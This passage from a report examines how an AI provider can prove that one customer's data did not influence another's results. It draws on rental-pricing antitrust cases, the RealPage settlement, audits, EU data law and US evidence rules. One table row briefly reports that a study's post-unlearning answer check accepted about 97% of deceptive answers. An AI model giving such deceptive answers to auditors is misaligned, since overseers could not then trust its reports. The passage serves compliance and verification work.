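Judge Markman relied partly on *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2025 after the hearing in *Mach*. Hotel guests had sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same software for recommending room prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim on appeal, holding that hotels have no less incentive to compete when they independently buy advice from the same company. An agreement among the hotels to follow the advice would be illegal, but the plaintiffs had not alleged one.

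In *Gibson*, both sides accepted that the software did not share any hotel's confidential information with the others, so nobody had to prove it by examining the code. The renters in *Mach* argued that their case was different because they disputed whether Yardi's software shared confidential information. Judge Markman answered that the source code had settled that question.

In the federal court in Seattle, a parallel case about the same Yardi software has gone differently. Holland & Knight (2024) reported that courts were beginning to agree that such cases could survive an early motion to dismiss if renters alleged that landlords knowingly contributed sensitive data to an algorithm that set prices for all its users. On 4 December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss *Duffy v. Yardi* and treated the allegations as classic price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. After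 the ruling in *Mach*, Yardi made the same source-code defence in *Duffy*. Law360's timeline of the case, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*, records that in March 2026 the renters opposed a quick ruling and asked for more information on how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents.

Later that month Judge Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state defendants because he had no jurisdiction over them, as Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026) reports. One property manager, FPI, had already agreed to settle for $2.8 million. By mid-October 2026 Judge Lasnik had largely denied Yardi summary judgment and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. He wanted more facts before ruling definitively, so he has not rejected the evidence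 from the code in *Duffy*. But code can show only what a program does with its data, and the renters' request concerned what employees had said to landlords.

*Mach* is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other courts. The clerk served the judgment on 20 October 2025. Cross's analysis three months later does not mention an appeal, but the renters may have filed one.

### What RealPage had to accept

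The US government took a different approach to RealPage, the largest seller of such software. The government alleged that RealPage had used landlords' confidential data both to train its models and to calculate prices for their competitors. The two sides settled, and Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed the previous November, sets separate limits for running the program and for training.

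While the program is running, it may not use non-public data from buildings with a different owner. The government allowed two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own history and its owner has no comparable building, the program may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

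The limits on training are looser:

- The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease that is still in effect. RealPage may treat a lease as ended if it appears in a copy of the database at least 16 months old.
- RealPage may use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.
- Models may not identify geographic effects narrower than the whole country, except that three existing models may go down to the level of a state.
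- RealPage must retrain any model whose training data breaks these rules.

If A's tenant renews for one year from January 2026 at $2,400, RealPage may not use that rent to calculate B's price during 2026. From January 2027 it may train the renewal model on that rent, and the model helps set B's recommended rents. The settlement thus permits some influence from older, less local data without measuring how much. RealPage could comply fully and still be unable to promise A non-use or noninterference. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) justifies the age limit on the ground that only about 7% of leases run for more than 12 months.

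The government also chose retraining over trying to remove data from a finished model. This avoids the weaknesses of heuristic unlearning, but the retrained model can still contain old data from competitors.

To check compliance, a monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage may inspect the code, interview employees and demand documents showing how RealPage trains its models. The monitor reports every year and serves for three years, and the government may extend that term by up to 18 months. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury, and the staff who advise landlords on prices must swear that they did not pass on competitors' data. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four. The monitor's reports stay confidential outside legal proceedings, so neither A nor B can normally read the evidence.

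The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) critically examines the government's settlement with RealPage. The government replied that the settlement fully resolves the concerns about rents, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). Renters pursued separate claims, and a court has now approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

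### New state laws

States have begun to regulate these programs directly, and their definitions affect what a provider would have to prove. California's Assembly Bill 325, which amended the Cartwright Act and took effect in January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. It does not exempt public data, so the rents that Yardi's callers collected would probably count as competitors' data. A plaintiff must still show an agreement in restraint of trade, or that someone coerced another business into adopting the algorithm's price. But a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, so more cases may reach discovery, when companies have to produce their code.

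New York went further and banned building owners from using software such as RealPage's to set rents. A federal judge in Manhattan blocked the law with a preliminary injunction in 2026. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage only "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts free speech. The state's attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

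### From readable code to learned weights

An expert who reads the code of Yardi's Revenue IQ can see the program multiply B's figures by a nationwide coefficient of 0.50, but cannot tell from that line whose buildings produced the number. To find out, the expert has to examine the program that calculated the coefficient and the data that went into it.

Trained models contain many more such numbers. The government's definition of training in the RealPage case includes random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. One branch might predict a 48% chance of renewal if the rent rises by more than 6%. A person can read that rule but cannot tell from it whose leases supplied the 48% and the 6%. A neural network is even harder to trace, because its individual weights do not correspond to rules that a person can read.

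Suppose the pump makers' provider followed Yardi's example and produced the code that answers B's questions. An expert would find instructions to load the weights, process the prompt and choose the next word, but no query that fetches A's drawings. The same would be true even if the provider had trained the model on all of A's drawings. The review would help rule out leaks through the running system if the expert also read the code for the document index, memory and cache.

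To check whether A's data reached the weights, the expert has to read the code that collects conversations, filters them and writes the training files. Suppose one line discards every conversation from a business account. If those conversations can't reach the training files any other way, the code rules out that route for anything A might have typed in its business account, much as Revenue IQ's code did for rents. The filter would still let through drawings that an engineer uploaded from a personal account.

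The pipeline code also cannot show what happened on a particular day. If a setting can turn the filter off, the expert needs the training records to see whether the filter was on when the provider built the April model. The provider may also have added the filter after training that model, or imported older files that never passed through it. Yardi's experts had a simpler task because Revenue IQ runs the same instructions each time a landlord asks for a price, whereas a provider trains a model once and then serves it for months.

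A court could still copy the first phase of *Mach*. The parties would agree on one question covering both training and the running system. The provider would then produce the pipeline code, training records and serving code before anyone argued about damages. If the provider will not show these to a competitor's experts, a monitor could inspect them in confidence, as under the RealPage settlement. The provider should also obtain sworn statements from employees who could read customers' conversations, as RealPage must from its pricing advisers, because an engineer can carry an idea from customer A's chats into a training exercise without running any program.

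## Putting the evidence into a compliance file

Questions about customer data rarely lead to a source code review. Usually someone in customer A's purchasing or legal department wants an answer before signing a contract and will accept a completed form, a certificate or an auditor's report. A regulator may ask for the same evidence later, and a judge may ask how reliable the methods behind it are. The provider can use one file for all of them if it records what each document establishes.

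### Questionnaires and control catalogues

Many American universities send software companies the HECVAT, a standard security and privacy questionnaire available from EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2026) lists more than 250 institutions as users. Version 4 added questions about AI in February 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025).

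One item, AISC-02, is close to the pump makers' question because it concerns whether users' data influences the company's model. *User Data Training & Model Influence*, an unofficial guide from HECVAT Pro, warns that companies often answer no and forget about fine-tuning, feedback loops or improvement programmes that use customer data. It also warns that they fail to distinguish using data during one session from training on it permanently.

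The provider fills in the form itself and can answer "no" without running a test. The University of Massachusetts encourages suppliers to keep a completed copy ready and says this speeds up purchasing. But a form completed in January may describe a model that the provider retired in June, so the provider should date its answer and list the model versions it covers.

Banks can use the control catalogue from FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for finance. One entry prohibits using customers' prompts, outputs, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text in a search index) or training data to train foundation models. Few published promises mention embeddings. The entry does not mention ratings or usage counts, and a small scoring model trained on customer A's chats might not count as a foundation model. The entry lists the threats that the control addresses but does not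 include a test.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a much larger catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. The latest version adds a section on model security and shows which controls correspond to parts of the EU's AI Act, the US government's AI risk framework and the standard ISO/IEC 42001 (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The alliance writes separate guidelines for auditors of each party. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* cover tenant isolation, logging and identity controls.

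The change-control checks in Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* are the most useful for claims about training. The auditor first compiles a complete list of model releases by comparing registries, training databases and deployment logs, so that the provider cannot leave a release out. The auditor then samples the releases, including fine-tuned models and emergency releases, and checks whether the provider recorded the dataset, settings and random seeds needed to repeat the training. The auditor also identifies every person and program able to change a model, and tests whether someone without permission can start a retraining run.

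These checks show whether the provider's records could support a claim of non-use, but they do not compare B's answers with and without A's data. Sampling can also miss violations. If an auditor examines 25 of several hundred training runs and finds no violations, up to about 11% of the runs could still break the rules, at 95% confidence.

The same guidelines call for backups of models and training data, with copies in distant locations. A backup of the April model would let an auditor ask it B's question again a year later. A backup of the training data may contain files that A asked the provider to delete, so the file should list those copies and explain what stops anyone from restoring them into a training set.

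### Audit reports and certificates

An independent accountant writes a SOC 2 report under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy, so A should check that the report covers both.

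ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify a company, auditors check that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them, documents its data and corrects problems. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires anyone to test whether A's data changed B's answers. A provider could satisfy both and still train on A's reports if its policies and contracts allowed that.

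The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely only on its provider's audits and that it commissions an independent assessment of its own AI use at least once a year. It also tells them to ask how the customer keeps its assurance current when the provider updates or retrains a model, and whether the customer looks for unapproved AI tools used by staff. A search for such tools might have found the engineer's personal account before the seal drawings went into it.

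### Lawyers' duties to their clients

Law firms ask about influence because they have a professional duty to keep clients' information confidential. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a "self-learning" tool, which may reuse what lawyers type into it. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion also considers leaks within one firm, where a tool could reveal one client's information to lawyers working for another.

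If the same firm represents both pump makers, it has to separate their matters itself, because the provider sees only one customer.

The Illinois ARDC, which investigates complaints against lawyers in that state, gives stricter advice in a guide to using AI. It tells lawyers that they should generally not put confidential information into any tool that may train on it. The guide cites an experiment in which researchers recovered personal details word for word from an early OpenAI model, although those details had appeared in only one training document.

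The guide also describes settings that a provider's compliance file should record. Logs kept to detect abuse often last 30 days even when the model runs under zero data retention, and human reviewers may read them. If a legal research company builds its product on another company's model, the research company, not the lawyer, controls the retention setting. The guide warns of a greater risk of leaks in a shared service with only basic logical separation between customers.

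### Data protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so it covers the names and phone numbers of A's engineers but not the tolerances of a pump seal. To protect those tolerances, A has to rely on its contract and on trade-secret law, which requires a company to have taken reasonable steps to keep its secret. A's copy of the compliance file can help show that it took those steps.

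Where the GDPR applies, an organisation must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. A provider that handles such data for A must follow A's documented instructions, give A the information needed to show that the provider complied, and allow audits. If the provider uses the data to train a shared model for its own purposes, it takes on the legal responsibilities of a controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Venable adds that some US state laws could treat such training as a sale of personal data, which would give people a right to opt out.

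A provider might reply that the finished model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed that argument in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to the EDPB's slides on the opinion (2025), a model can count as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, either directly or by asking it questions.

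Regulators can ask for audits, evidence of how the developer chose and prepared the data, and tests of whether the model resists membership inference, word-for-word extraction and reconstruction of its training data. The EDPB therefore comes closer to requiring a technical test than any of the questionnaires or catalogues do. But a model that passes may still have learned from the data. For example, it could reveal nothing about A's engineers and still give B the temperature at which A's seal failed.

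A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that if a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data but the resulting model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not make later use of the model unlawful. Regulators can still fine the developer for the original training or order it to erase the data, and the opinion allows them in some cases to order the erasure of the model itself.

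The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 revise its approach to anonymity. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). If the provider replaces every name in A's chats with a number and gives the text to a separate company that trains models, the text might be anonymous for that company but still personal data for the provider, which can match the numbers to accounts. A contract that permits training on "anonymised data" should therefore specify who must be unable to identify people.

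A proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would write a similar test into the GDPR. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it would also state explicitly that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI. In February 2026, the EDPB and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions objected that the new definition would go further than the courts have and could encourage companies to look for loopholes (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*).

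### Promises the US government can enforce

In January 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could break the law by secretly training on customers' data after promising not to. This applies wherever the promise appears, including in advertising.

The FTC can also demand more than deletion of the data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with those customers' biometric data. Under wording like this, the company could not have kept a model by showing that each customer's effect on it was too small to measure. A provider that wants to be safe from such an order therefore needs evidence that it did not use customers' data to develop its models.

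### What a court needs from a method

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Judges assess a method's reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether anyone has tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. State courts can differ, and California still asks whether experts generally accept a new scientific technique.

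If the provider uses a membership test to clear itself, the judge needs the test's miss rate, which was about 96% for documents that a model had read once. The test's 1% false positive rate matters if A is accusing the provider, but an expert can easily quote it by mistake when the provider is defending itself.

Rule 702 also requires the expert to apply the method reliably to the case, and a miss rate measured on public text may not hold for pump drawings. The provider should therefore measure the rate in its own training process by planting files from invented customers.

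Federal rule-makers have also been considering computer-generated evidence that no expert explains. Suppose the provider's support manager prints a page from an internal program showing "influence of customer A: 0.00" and testifies only that she pressed the button. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) found that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such testimony. It had proposed a new Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine output offered without an expert.

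Public comment on the proposal closed on 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, but in May the committee decided to study a revised version instead of advancing the original. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

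Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has suggested another solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements made by AI. That would particularly suit a tempting kind of evidence, the assistant's own denial. If B's designer asks the assistant whether it used A's files, a "no" is worth very little, because the model has no list of its training documents to consult.

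The committee's revised draft has no legal force, but its notes give a useful list of questions for any method in the file:

- Has someone validated the method in circumstances similar to this case?
- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can someone reproduce or audit the result?
- Have independent people evaluated it, and can the other side get access to it?
- If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, have validation studies shown a low error rate?

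The provider should also be able to prove that the records are genuine. The committee has a working draft of a separate rule, 901(c), for evidence that someone may have fabricated with AI. If A's case began with a screenshot of B's answer, the provider could claim that the screenshot was fake. Under the draft, the provider would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and A would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic.

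*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee had still not approved the draft as of its October meeting. The committee's reporter has proposed a list of warning signs, such as a missing original file or gaps in the record of who held it. A log entry that the provider sealed with a dated fingerprint on the day of the complaint would avoid both of these warning signs.

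### The methods compared

The table applies these questions to the main methods. The error rates come from the experiments and calculations described above, and most apply only to conditions like the ones tested.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Known error rate | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | That a route is closed, whatever data A supplies | What the weights learned, or which settings were on that day | None measured | Whoever confirms that the code is complete and was in use |
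| Leak probes between test accounts | A leak, or an upper limit on the leak rate | Faults that affect only untested accounts | 300 clean probes allow a leak rate of up to 1% | Whoever chose the probes and accounts |
| Exact rerun of B's question without A's files | Whether those files changed that answer while the system was running | Influence through the weights | None measured | Whoever recorded the original inputs |
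| Remote attestation | Which software answered B | That the software is correct, or what trained the model | None measured | The hardware maker and anyone with physical access |
| Training log with 1% replay | That A's exact text is not in the declared batches | That no paraphrases or ratings were used | Misses 100 undeclared steps 37% of the time, and a single one 99% | The protected logging program and the holder of the dated fingerprints |
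| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | That the adapter came from a committed dataset | What shaped the starting model | Negligible in theory, but larger if the proof accepts a loose tolerance | Whoever labelled the data |
| Canary | That the provider trained on A's marked text | That it did not | At most 1% false alarms for a top-ten rank among 1,000; miss rate varies | The holder of the sealed list |
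| Membership test | A sign that a text was in training | That it was not | Missed 96% of documents read once, at 1% false alarms | Whoever built the reference model |
| PRISM | Support for non-use of a whole dataset | Non-use of a few files | No false clearances in eight trials, compatible with a rate of up to 31% | Whoever chose the reference models and settings |
| Influence scores | Which documents to examine first | An absence of influence | Rate of false clearances unknown | Whoever chose the method |
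| Retraining without A's data | The size of A's effect, within a margin | An effect of exactly zero | 98 runs on each side miss the $20,000 effect 20% of the time | Whoever removed A's data and everything derived from it |
| Customer-level differential privacy | An upper limit on influence through training | Zero influence, or safety of the running system | The limit is proved; the rate of coding errors is unknown | Whoever reviewed the code and grouped data by customer |
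| Checking a model's answers after unlearning | That the removal failed | That it succeeded | Accepted about 97% of deceptive answers in one study | The provider that supplies the answers |

Canaries and leak probes are probably the easiest methods to defend in court. Their false alarm rates or upper limits follow from simple arithmetic that a judge can check, although an expert must still show that the test could detect the kind of use at issue. Differential privacy rests on a published theorem, so any dispute would be about the provider's code. Training logs may be too new to be widely accepted.

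Influence scores would be the hardest to defend as proof of absence, because nobody knows how often they wrongly clear data, but an expert could still use them to explain why the auditor read certain documents first. A court can admit a method for one conclusion and reject it for another, so each expert's report should state a conclusion no stronger than the second column allows.

### Building the file

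1. **Write down the claim.** The provider chooses one of the five meanings and fixes its scope before seeing any results.

2. **Map the routes.** For each answer covered by the claim, the provider lists every route by which A's data could have reached it, through the weights, the running system or its own staff, and names the company that controls each one. The provider marks each route as closed, limited, open or unknown, and leaves none out.

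3. **Attach the design evidence.** A closed route needs a reason why it is closed, such as the code that discards business conversations before training, along with evidence that this code was running on the relevant dates. A limited route needs the limit and its derivation, such as a cap on each customer's contribution to an average.

4. **Add the test results.** The provider reports each test with its sample size, its confidence limit and the smallest effect it could have detected, and includes failed and abandoned tests. Limits for separate routes also need combining. If the file gives five separate 95% limits, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%. To keep 95% confidence in the file as a whole, the provider can calculate each of the five at 99%. At that level, 3,000 clean probes rule out a leak rate above about 0.15%, compared with 0.1% at the 95% level.

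5. **List the exceptions.** Ratings, aggregates and de-identified text belong here even if the contract permits their use, because A's permission does not remove their influence. The provider states what it used, in which model, and whether anyone measured the effect.

6. **Arrange independent access.** The auditor needs confidential material from both A and the provider, including a copy of the running system, so the parties should agree on one auditor whom both accept. A should have the right to choose some of the probes, and the auditor should keep a sealed copy of the evidence.

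7. **Set the conditions for a new check.** A yearly audit is too slow for a provider that changes its model every few weeks. The file should name the changes that end its validity, such as a new model version, a new training filter, different cache software, a new outside tool or a change to the terms of service. After each one, the provider repeats the checks that the change could affect. A new cache does not require another search of the old training logs, but a new model requires logs of its own.

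### Two assurance statements

Suppose the provider has followed these steps for the pump makers. Its auditor has searched the complete logs of model 4.2 and the earlier models it came from, replayed 1% of the training steps, read the search code, and sent probes between test accounts. The table compares phrases from a common marketing statement with what this evidence would support.

| Common statement | Statement the evidence supports | Reason for the difference |
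|---|---|---|
| "Your data…" | "This statement covers the files and messages that customer A sent through its business account from 1 January to 30 September 2026." | An engineer's personal account has different terms, and nobody searched for its contents. |
| "…is never used to train our AI." | "No run of 32 tokens from that material appears in the logged training text of model 4.2 or of the models the provider built it from." | "Never" includes the future, and "our AI" includes models that nobody audited. The search could not find paraphrases or single figures such as 214 °C. |
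| "We guarantee it." | "The audit had a 95% chance of detecting undeclared training data if it was used in 300 steps. It could easily have missed a few steps." | Replaying 1% of steps gives strong evidence only against large-scale cheating. |
| "We use only anonymous feedback to improve our services." | "The provider used ratings by A's staff to train the model that scored answers for model 4.2. It has not measured their effect." | Removing names does not remove influence, and the rating comes with a conversation. |
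| "Customers are completely isolated." | "The search code returns only the asking customer's passages. None of 3,000 probes between 40 test accounts leaked, so at 99% confidence no more than about 1.5 in 1,000 such requests would." | The code review covers document searches. The probes add a limit for requests like those tested, and neither rules out every fault. |
| "Nothing you enter can affect anyone else's results." | "Customers share processors, so A's requests can delay B's answers and occasionally change their wording through rounding. The provider does not claim noninterference." | Only batch-invariant computation and separate machines would support the stronger sentence. |
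| "Our SOC 2 report confirms this." | "The auditor's report applies to model 4.2 and the system that served it in September 2026. It expires when either changes." | A SOC 2 report covers the company's controls over a period, and does not test one customer's influence on another's answers. |

The longer statement would let A negotiate about particular gaps. A could ask the provider to switch off ratings for its accounts, or to serve B from a model finished before A uploaded anything. The longer statement would also protect the provider. If a provider publishes the common statement while its own file records that it trained on A's ratings, the file becomes evidence that the provider knew its promise was false.
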